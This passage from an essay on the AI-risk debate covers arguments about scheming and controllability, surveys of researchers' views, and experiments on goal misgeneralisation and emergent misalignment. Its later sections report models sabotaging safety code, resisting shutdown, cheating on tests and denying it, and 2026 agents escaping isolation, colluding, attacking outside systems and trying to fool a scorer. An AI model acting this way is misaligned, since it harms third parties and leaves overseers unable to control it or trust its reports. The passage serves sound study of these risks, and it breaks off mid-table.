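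Grace also objected that individual intelligence gives people little power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day for a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. So an AI somewhat cleverer than a person should not be expected to outdo a whole society. But developers can run many copies of one AI, as MIRI had told Cegłowski, and Grace guessed that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating.

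*Cruxes in Katja Grace's counterarguments* judged all three main parts of the case likely, but said that giving up any one of them would change its overall estimate. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argued that existing work had already filled the gaps on Grace's list, or that the gaps disappeared in a slightly different version of the argument.

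### "AI is easy to control"

In 2023 two neural network researchers, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, challenged the deep-learning version of the case. Pope was at Oregon State University, and Belrose worked on interpretability, the study of what happens inside networks. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope had just won a $50,000 prize for an essay against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI suddenly becomes much more capable and its values diverge from ours. Their joint essay, *AI is easy to control*, put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent.

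They rejected a comparison that advocates often made between evolution and training. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, yet people use contraception, so advocates reasoned that training a mind for one thing may produce a mind that wants something else. Pope had argued in *My objections to “We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* that evolution was a poor guide because it could shape only genes and left each brain to learn for itself, while gradient descent adjusts the trained network directly.

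Belrose and Pope argued, much as LeCun had in 2019, that AIs are easier to control than people. Developers can change every weight in a network. If part of a network were used for secret plotting, they argued, gradient descent would tend to repurpose it to improve the network's score.

Soares replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that having the weights is very different from understanding them. That is true, but gradient descent can change a network that nobody understands. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* criticised the essay for treating loss of control and misalignment as separate worries, when advocates fear loss of control largely because they expect misalignment.

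Gradient descent gives developers very fine control over anything that affects the training score. But a network that behaves well for a bad reason gets the same score as one that behaves well for a good reason, unless the bad reason somehow lowers its score. How easy AI is to control therefore depends partly on how likely training is to produce a network that behaves well for a bad reason.

### The counting argument

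Carlsmith studied that question in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He used the word *schemer* for an AI that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One argument for expecting schemers works by counting:

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since behaving well in training would help it achieve nearly all of them.
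3. So more of the possible models that earn a high reward are schemers.
4. Other things being equal, training will probably produce one.

Carlsmith preferred a looser version. He argued that there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer, and that the possibility deserves serious weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids them all.

Belrose and Pope replied in February 2024, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, that the same reasoning predicts that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example was a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the network could give any of 19,999 answers to each one it has not seen. The number of ways to answer all the problems while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and in almost all of them the network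 fails on new problems. The counting argument therefore predicts that the network will fail, but such networks do learn to add.

Other researchers showed that bad networks are possible by deliberately training some that got nearly all their training examples right but did no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often quite similar to the good ones that ordinary training produces.

Belrose and Pope blamed the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when nobody knows a reason to favour one. It works for dice because manufacturers make each face equally likely to land up. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. If the only two are "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event has a 50 per cent chance. They also doubted that a network keeps its goal in a separate place that could hold any goal. In their view, a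 network learns many habits, and "goal" is a word people use to summarise them. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent.

Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, replied that the essay made a basic mathematical mistake by counting possible behaviours instead of the programs that produce them. Suppose every program is a string of 100 random bits. A program that adds needs 40 of them, and the other 60 can be anything, so 2^60 strings add correctly. A program that memorises the training answers needs 70 bits to store them, and the remaining 30 determine what it does with new problems. Only 2^30 strings memorise, even including every way they might handle those problems, so programs that add outnumber them by about a billion to one. When applied to programs, the counting argument therefore implies that networks will generalise.

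The same method can be applied to scheming. Suppose any capable model needs 40 bits for planning, and an honest one needs another 20 to specify what people want. If a schemer needs only 10 extra bits to work out that it should behave well in training, schemers outnumber honest models by 1,024 to 1. If a schemer needs 30 extra bits, honest models outnumber schemers by the same ratio. Nobody knows the real figures or how closely training a network resembles drawing random bits. Belrose doubted that the mathematical notion of simplicity behind such calculations is relevant to real networks.

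Carlsmith defended his looser version with an example. If a man goes to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one, someone who knows nothing about his tastes should think it quite likely that he chose a Chinese one. Learning that he played golf the week before, although the city has many more cinemas than golf courses, should not change that estimate much. Carlsmith argued that, in the same way, the fact that networks generalise counts against scheming only if the tendency that makes them generalise also works against schemers. He did not see why it should, since a schemer pursues the same goal during training and afterwards.

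Belrose and Pope suggested one reason. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer must switch from good behaviour to bad on a subtle cue. A video game experiment gives some support to their general view. An agent trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end learned to run to the right and ignore the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels was enough to correct this, although countless other wrong rules would also have fitted those levels. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, and a system capable of scheming could do well in training with almost any long-term goal.

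The essay refutes the simple version of the counting argument, in which every behaviour or goal is equally likely, but it does not establish that the probability of scheming is as low as 0.1 per cent. Refuting the argument removes one reason to expect scheming. Confidence that scheming won't happen requires evidence about what training favours, and Carlsmith thought such evidence would be more useful than further philosophy about indifference. He also thought that the extra thinking a schemer has to do probably counts against scheming more than the simplicity of its goal counts for it, which supports the critics.

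The two sides were still arguing in 2026, when *Counting arguments in AI safety* restated the reasoning. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares that reasoning to creationists' calculations that a working protein could never arise by chance. Those calculations leave out natural selection, just as a simple count of goals leaves out gradient descent. But natural selection favours whatever reproduces, whether or not anyone wants it, and gradient descent likewise favours whatever scores well. The comparison shows that training can find very rare networks, but not that it will find ones with good goals.

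### Whether a changing argument deserves suspicion

Jenner and Treutlein answered Grace by changing the argument slightly, and a sceptic might have wondered whether any objection could count against the conclusion. Ngo had raised this problem himself in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*. After a 2019 conference, he identified six separate arguments for working on AI safety. He wrote that when a field keeps its conclusions while its reasons change, people may be reasoning towards what they already believe.

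Critics have made the charge more bluntly. *Against Doom and Pause AI* attributes belief in inevitable doom more to the appeal of the idea than to any particular argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute. Listing many arguments does not answer these criticisms, because the arguments can overlap. AI Impacts acknowledges that several of its ten arguments describe the same route to the same catastrophe, so the ten should not count as separate pieces of evidence.

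Ngo also gave a reply he credited to Beth Barnes, another safety researcher. People in the 1930s could have worried about nuclear weapons because of deliberate use, accidents, political instability or a chain reaction much larger than expected. They might have disagreed about all of these and still been right to worry. Like the story of Rutherford and Szilard, though, this example involves a danger that proved real.

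Arguments can also change because the audience does. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that people used to doubt that superintelligence was possible or that it would seek power, but that many of the people he now talked to had other objections. Sceptics' reasons changed too. Ng had said in 2016 that dangerous AI was too far off to work on, and by 2023 Belrose and Pope were saying AI would be easy to control. On both sides the newer arguments often came from different people, which is less suspicious than one person replacing a failed argument with another.

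A change in someone's reasons is more suspicious when their confidence stays the same. A person who thought catastrophe 90 per cent likely because they expected AI to improve itself within days, and who now expects gradual progress, should lower that figure unless the newer argument supports it independently. It also matters whether a revision makes the argument easier to test. The deep-learning version is easier to test than the one it replaced, because it implies that more capable models will get better at recognising when they are in training, and that a model with long-term goals may behave well during training to keep those goals.

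## 2022 to 2025: Studies of what researchers believe and what changes their minds

By 2022 safety advocates had a version of their case in machine-learning researchers' own terms. Several people then tried to find out whether those terms helped, what researchers believed, and whether argument could change their minds.

### Explaining instead of convincing

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations he had as a student in Tübingen, Germany. They ranged from chats beside conference posters to invited talks. Most of the academics were doctoral students.

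Listeners took Hobbhahn more seriously when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a network behaves as it does, than when he began with extinction. Someone who can't picture how AI could kill everyone may assume that the speaker just wants attention. Hobbhahn admits to similar doubts when people tell him that overuse of fertiliser will end civilisation. When a commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes, he replied that many of his conversations did reach extinction, but only after about half an hour.

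He also stopped trying to convince people. When he had tried, most conversations felt like failures, and he was less willing to engage with criticism because he assumed he was right. He did better when he explained why some people worry and then suggested safety research close to the listener's own field. Some listeners responded by looking for ways to describe their existing work as safety research, which he had once done himself.

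Even people who agreed with him rarely changed what they did. Doctoral students needed publications, and they knew that moving into a small and slightly suspect field could end their careers. Similarly, Gates's interviewees who accepted the alignment argument were no more willing to work on alignment than those who didn't.

Hobbhahn's advice is plausible, but he gives no counts of how people reacted to each approach, and he was judging his own conversations. Over the same years he became more practised and more senior, and AI became more impressive. Any of these could have made his listeners friendlier.

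### Which texts researchers like

Gates and Burns (2022) tested the point about framing more directly in a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* They asked about 28 researchers who had published at major machine-learning conferences to rate eight introductory texts and talks from 1 to 7 for how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

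The researchers liked Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI* best, followed by Gates's own talk about the interviews and an essay Sam Bowman wrote for his fellow language researchers. Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI came last, just below Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard with deep learning. Advocates tend to admire both. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for texts by people who work on AI. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

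The ranking at the top is uncertain. Steinhardt's posts scored 5.7 for liking and Gates's talk 5.4, and a reader calculated that a gap this large would appear by chance about 29 per cent of the time if people liked the two equally. Everyone also went through the material in the same order and could see who had written it, so a well-known name may have raised some scores. Gates was paying the participants, so they may have been polite about the talk, although Gates noted that they seemed happy to criticise.

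A bigger limit is that the study did not measure whether anyone changed their mind about the risk. The Steinhardt posts that the researchers read contain little about catastrophe, so someone could agree with all of them and be no more worried than before. One commenter's untested guess was that a typical researcher would read them and carry on as usual, while someone who watched Gates's talk would at least learn the main arguments.

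### Persuasive arguments and true ones

The study started a dispute about what such tests are for. One critic objected that it seemed to assume the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work, and wanted to know why well-informed researchers had different priorities. Gates replied that the interviews had covered that question, and added that someone with selfish aims might rationally go on building AI even if the risk was high. Selfish aims could explain why a person accepts the argument and does nothing, but not why so many interviewees rejected it.

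Another commenter suggested that researchers liked the safety texts that left out the main safety concerns. If so, the researchers objected to the content of the other texts, and better presentation would not answer their objection.

Another commenter proposed starting with the least controversial ideas and letting people think about where these lead. After a few months they might be more open to the argument about extinction, or might even come up with it themselves. This alarmed another reader, who thought the method would work just as well for false claims as for true ones. The reader wrote that advocates should discard their case if its strength didn't depend on its being true. The commenter who had proposed the method answered that it didn't involve saying anything untrue and that sceptics would be welcome to use it too. The commenter also argued that directing someone's attention to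 a topic leaves them freer to disagree than pushing them to a conclusion.

Both have a point. Teachers also start with what their pupils will accept, and that is not usually considered deceitful. But if advocates test many versions of an argument and keep the ones people like, the ones they keep will be appealing but not necessarily sound. Advocates who drop whatever researchers dislike also lose what they could have learned from the criticism. Carlsmith's talk may have scored low because it was too philosophical for this audience or because the audience noticed a weakness in it, and we can't tell which from a rating of 1 to 7.

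It also matters whether the listener hears the main claim. Hobbhahn's conversations often eventually turned to extinction. A commenter under *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* recommended choosing topics to suit the listener's politics: unemployment and concentrated power for the left, and censorship and military misuse for libertarians. These are real concerns, but an academic who has heard only about censorship has not heard the danger-by-default argument, so can't have accepted it.

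### How many researchers are worried

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 researchers who had published in leading venues. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Two other versions of the question produced medians of 5 or 10 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

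The answers varied widely. Half were 5 per cent or less, but *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a mean of 16.2 per cent. The higher half must therefore have averaged at least 27 per cent.

The question covers anything AI might cause, including through deliberate misuse, given the precautions the respondent expects people to take. None of these figures therefore estimates the danger by default. A researcher could accept the whole danger-by-default argument but answer 1 per cent because they trust those precautions, while another could reject the argument but answer 10 per cent because terrorists might use AI to make a weapon.

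In January 2024 headlines said that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected. The survey could have overstated concern if worried people were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that about 15 per cent of those invited took part, and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the last page. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

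This is good evidence that committed advocates did not produce the headline figure. But this group included people who couldn't remember ever considering the subject, and for them 5 per cent may mean little more than "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". AI Impacts treats the answers as rough guesses, and argues that they still refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

The surveys also show that researchers' estimates of the risk depend little on when they expect advanced AI to arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (machines that outperform people at every task) moved from 2060 to 2047. Yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2023 as in 2016. The 2023 survey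 drew on more venues than the earlier ones, so the groups are not strictly comparable, but the result fits the point that a shorter timeline supports only the first step of the argument.

### Asking for worries instead of probabilities

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 that asked researchers to name the one thing about AI that worried them most. The team thought asking experts for probabilities was a mistake, because a single number hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They sorted the written answers into categories. Of the 4,260 completed surveys they analysed, about 3,700 included an answer to this question.

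Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Nearly a quarter mentioned malicious use, misuse or overuse of AI, or too much trust in it, and 9 per cent mentioned misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers see AI as a fairly normal technology and that public debate gives extinction too much attention.

The 3.4 per cent is weaker evidence that researchers dismiss extinction than it seems. The answers were so varied that the largest category, malicious use, had only 10.6 per cent. Another 4 per cent of answers concerned alignment and control, the problem that leads most safety advocates to fear extinction. And somebody who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance may still name misinformation, which is already happening, as their greatest worry. The two surveys can therefore both be right.

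The surveys' organisers also criticised each other's methods. AI Impacts puts the response rate for the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at 4 per cent, while they report 7.6 per cent. The higher figure includes everyone who started the survey (7,595 of the 99,516 people invited), and the lower one includes only those whose answers were analysed. Both are well below the 15 per cent response rate for AI Impacts' own survey.

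Fifty-one per cent of O'Donovan's respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable, though the survey did not define AGI. Of those who agreed, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2 per cent named hype. Among those who disagreed, the figures were 1 per cent and 10 per cent. Gates had also found that people seldom worry about AGI unless they expect it to arrive.

Unease about the pace of AI is much more common than fear of extinction. In the same survey, four in ten opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29 per cent were in favour (Tech Brew, 2025). *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The questions differ too much for the two surveys to show a trend, and a researcher can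 want AI to slow down for reasons unrelated to losing control of it.

### Nine statements about AI

An estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe (in slang, a "P(doom)"), such as 5 per cent, doesn't show which step of the argument a person doubts. To investigate this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) used a language model to extract the objections from 42 of Gates's interviews and turned the nine most common into statements.

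Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people and got 111 responses (about 10 per cent). Most of those contacted had published at NeurIPS. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table shows the share who agreed with each statement before reading anything, and the average answer in each group on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

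| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
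| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Academics were nearly as inclined as safety researchers to expect that advanced AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but they were far more confident that people could turn it off anyway. If these averages reflect what individuals think, many academics who say "we can switch it off" accept that a machine might resist but expect its resistance to fail. Russell's coffee robot argument would not change their minds, because it shows only that a machine would have a reason to resist.

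Field found that the answers were correlated. People who saw future AI as a tool without goals were more likely to think that the risks were overstated and that the off switch would work. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who expected AI to have self-preservation drives were more likely to think that researchers should be concerned. Field describes these as two world views, "AI as a controllable tool" and "AI as an uncontrollable agent".

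Although the answers are correlated, they do not divide researchers into two camps. In the survey, 77 per cent agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, even though the two belong to opposite world views. A researcher can consistently think that a danger deserves attention but gets too much of it.

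### Does doubt come from unfamiliarity?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain terms. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well. People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. For example, 15 per cent of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) thought we could always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concluded that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the safety research than from disagreeing with it.

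The same figures would appear if concern led people to learn the terms. People who start to worry about AI read about it and soon come across the phrase "instrumental convergence". This certainly happened to part of the sample, because most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship for people who already wanted to work on safety. Safety researchers made up only 9 per cent of respondents, but they can account for much of the difference. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about 4 of them trusted the off switch. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers who all distrusted it, then 22 per cent of the other 18 trusted it. That is still below 41 per cent, but in so small a group the gap could easily be chance.

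The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Some respondents may have known the idea without knowing its name, since half expected self-preservation drives to emerge, more than twice as many as knew the term well or fairly well.

A sceptic could use Field's reasoning to argue that the most concerned respondents worry because they don't know how AI works, since they were slightly less familiar with machine-learning terms such as "Markov random fields". Neither inference is safe, and some sceptics in the survey gave reasons that had little to do with unfamiliarity. One complained that a reading extrapolated naively from a graph, and noted that extrapolating Moore's law, the steady shrinking of computer components, in the same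 way would lead to transistors smaller than the smallest length in physics.

Other studies give little support to the theory that unfamiliarity with the arguments causes doubt. In AI Impacts' survey, respondents who had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of the risk as everyone else. If the theory were right, their estimate should have been lower. At a 2026 talk on human extinction at Harvard, audience members who knew the arguments well arrived with about the same estimates as those who didn't, but they had all chosen to attend, so the result is weak evidence about researchers in general. Unfamiliarity probably explains some people's doubts but not most of the disagreement.

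### Readings, a talk and an interview

Field also tried to separate cause from effect by teaching people the arguments and seeing whether their views changed. Each participant was randomly assigned one of four short readings: an excerpt from Stuart Russell on alignment; Bill Joy's warning about the dangers of new technologies; a vivid scenario of rapid AI progress by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher; or, for comparison, a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Participants then rated the nine statements again. They liked Russell's excerpt most, and their views moved slightly towards concern, but no reading had a significant effect.

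Only 87 participants got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the null result doesn't show that reading has no effect. Answers varied so much that the final averages of two such groups would have to differ by about 0.7 points on the five-point scale before chance became an unlikely explanation. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading is more sensitive, but it would still detect only a large effect from five minutes of reading.

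Gates's interviews seem to have done much more, since about half of the researchers who replied months later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. An interview lasts nearly an hour, and the interviewer can answer the researcher's own objections. But the studies also measured different things, because Gates asked people whether the conversation had affected them, while Field compared their answers to the same statements before and after. Someone can sincerely report a lasting effect and still give the same answers as before. To tell whether conversation works better than reading, someone would have to randomly assign researchers to one or the other and ask both groups the same questions months later.

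The Harvard event falls between the two. Nate Soares of MIRI spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions from the audience and from the physicist Greg Kestin, who put common counterarguments to him. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their mean estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent.

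Newcomers were the most likely to become more worried. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22 per cent raised it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares rightly call the evidence about experts weak. The study had no comparison group, Soares was both the speaker and an author, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree. Few people in the audience were academics. Still, the results suggest why a method that works on the public may fail with capabilities researchers, many of whom have heard the arguments before and already have a reply.

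### Eight weeks of argument

A Forecasting Research Institute project published in 2024 gave participants much longer than a few minutes or an hour. It brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk, who came from an earlier forecasting tournament, and 11 experts concerned about it. For eight weeks the two sides read background material, made forecasts and argued online. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

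| Median chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned experts | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. The discussion contributed little to this change. The concerned experts said they had lowered their estimate mainly because politicians and the public were starting to take the risk seriously.

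This result is the best evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments. The 22 participants are too few to represent anyone else, and the institute did not choose them for building AI. People who volunteer for such a project may also be unusually sure of their views. But the median sceptic's estimate of the risk moved by 0.02 percentage points after 80 hours, which is far more time than any advocate can expect a working researcher to give.

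The discussion was more successful at showing where the two sides differed. The sceptics expected AI to need fundamental breakthroughs and advanced robots before it could threaten humanity's existence. They thought only a small share of possible goals would give an AI a reason to kill everyone, that killing everyone would be very hard, and that society would notice the danger and respond. The concerned experts disagreed on each point, so the two sides disagreed about nearly every step of the danger-by-default argument.

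Over a longer period the gap almost closed. The median sceptic gave a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40 per cent. The sceptics expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned experts in about 2045. The thousand-year question included catastrophes that were not existential, so its figures can't be compared directly with those for 2100. Even so, these sceptics thought dangerous AI was possible but a long way off, and that people would have centuries to prepare.

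The institute also looked for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. It asked participants how they would revise their estimates for 2100 if various things happened, then calculated how much settling each crux could be expected to narrow the gap. The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow a gap of about 25 percentage points by only 1.2 points. However, the participants were guessing how they would react to evidence that did not yet exist, and they might react differently to seeing a real model misbehave.

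## 2022 to 2026: "Show me an example", experiments on models and real incidents

Some of Gates's interviewees wanted to see examples of the problem in existing systems before they would consider working on it, and the researchers who rated introductory texts also asked for evidence. Advocates used to answer this reasonable request by saying that the worst failures would appear only in systems more capable than today's, which may be true but can't persuade anyone who doubts it. Advocates can now offer experiments and several real incidents, though most of these are relevant to only one or two steps of the danger-by-default argument.

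### "It learns what we reward"

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues used the video game CoinRun to test whether an agent that earns its reward has learned the goal its designers had in mind. When they moved the game's coin to random places after training, the agent still dealt competently with enemies and obstacles, but it pursued the wrong goal, running to the right and ignoring the coin.

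Measuring how badly such an agent fails takes some care, because the agent will run into many coins by accident on its way to the end of a level. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), trained one on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference of 3.63 points may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

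*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that moving the coin in a few training levels fixes this fault, as does placing it at random within the right-hand fifth of every level. But the researchers already knew that the coin's position was the problem, whereas nobody has a list of everything that happened to accompany reward during a large language model's training.

### "Bad behaviour stays narrow"

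Betley and colleagues (2025) found that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with programming. They took language models that had already been through safety training, including GPT-4o, and trained them further on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without mentioning the flaws. After this training, GPT-4o gave answers hostile to people or to their interests about a fifth of the time on a small set of selected questions, while the original model gave none. This is evidence against the objection, open to a sceptic who accepts the earlier examples, that such faults are local. On that view, an agent with the wrong goal plays one game badly, and a model that learns to write careless code will presumably do only that.

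The comparisons are more informative than the rate. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. Flawed code alone therefore does not cause the effect. The models apparently learned something about the kind of assistant that secretly adds flaws to a user's program, and applied it in other contexts.

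In November 2025 Anthropic reported a similar result, using training closer to what companies do. Its researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where those cheats earned reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to help with code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In another version of the experiment, they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

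These results make accidents in training more worrying, because a small fault can have wide effects. They also suggest a simple remedy, since one line of context stopped most of the spread. The experiments are compatible with Belrose and Pope's view that a network learns many habits, but the habits are more closely connected than that view might suggest.

Some studies have found that models interfere with attempts to shut them down, occasionally even when explicitly told not to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

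### The comparison with talking apes

By 2025 many safety researchers thought that models were beginning to scheme, that is, to secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* that the evidence was not good enough to say either way. They all worked at UK AISI, so they were not hostile to safety research.

They compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, counted the signs, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim also seemed to be repeating signs for food and tickling until he got the treat, rather than using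 grammar, and one 16-sign "sentence" was mostly repeated requests for an orange.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in research on scheming. People often repeat the story that GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to him to get past a test meant to block robots, but they seldom mention that a researcher had suggested hiring someone and did the web browsing for the model. Many studies also lack a comparison group. In one, OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of its chess games against a stronger program. Summerfield and colleagues accept that figure as evidence of cheating, but the study also counted unexpected moves as possible hacks, and those may have been bad moves.

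They also complained that the scenarios were contrived. In an experiment where a model blackmailed an employee, the designers had ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. This shows that a model can produce blackmail, but not how often it would do so in an ordinary office. They also objected to researchers using human terms for models, such as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm, because a model can play almost any part, and playing one convincingly reveals nothing about its own character.

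Their most useful suggestion is to keep an experiment's structure but change its story. If a model was told to recommend one dessert but had information that another was better, nobody would be alarmed to see it waver between them. A model told both to finish its sums at all costs and to shut itself down is in much the same position, but when it wavers, researchers report that it resists shutdown.

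This objection is strong against many claims about what models intend, but weaker against claims about what they do. An operator who needs a machine to stop has the same problem even if it keeps running only because its instructions conflicted. The comparison with an actor is also weaker when a model can affect the real world, since a model playing a burglar while connected to a real network can break into real computers. Summerfield and colleagues would probably agree, since they argued that the risk deserves to be taken seriously and therefore needs better experiments.

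The CoinRun experiment avoids most of their criticisms. It has a clear hypothesis, a measured failure rate and a comparison with agents trained on more varied levels, and nobody needs to describe the agent as scheming. The emergent misalignment experiment also avoids many of them, because Betley and colleagues had control groups and did not ask the models to play villains, though they chose the questions. Anthropic's experiment used realistic tasks, but the researchers supplied the cheats. The criticisms apply much more strongly to the blackmail result and the simplest shutdown tests.

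More careful tests for sabotage have not always found it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models work as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. In later tests, UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to share the problem. The institute warned that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

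### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026 AI developers and testers began to report cases that nobody had staged. On 8 July OpenAI started running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

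Many of the agents that started looking for a way to cheat had been given impossible tasks, because the flaw they were supposed to use could not get them into the program. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, writes that within four hours the agents had found a cheat that worked on every task. They could have submitted the flags and passed, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. They spent days trying to fool this check, which, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not included.

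Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. In August, UK AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real people during one of the institute's tests.

| | OpenAI's agents | Claude in Anthropic's tests | Claude Mythos 5 in UK AISI's test |
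|---|---|---|---|
| How they reached outside systems | They broke out of an isolated environment | A misconfiguration left internet access open | UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access |
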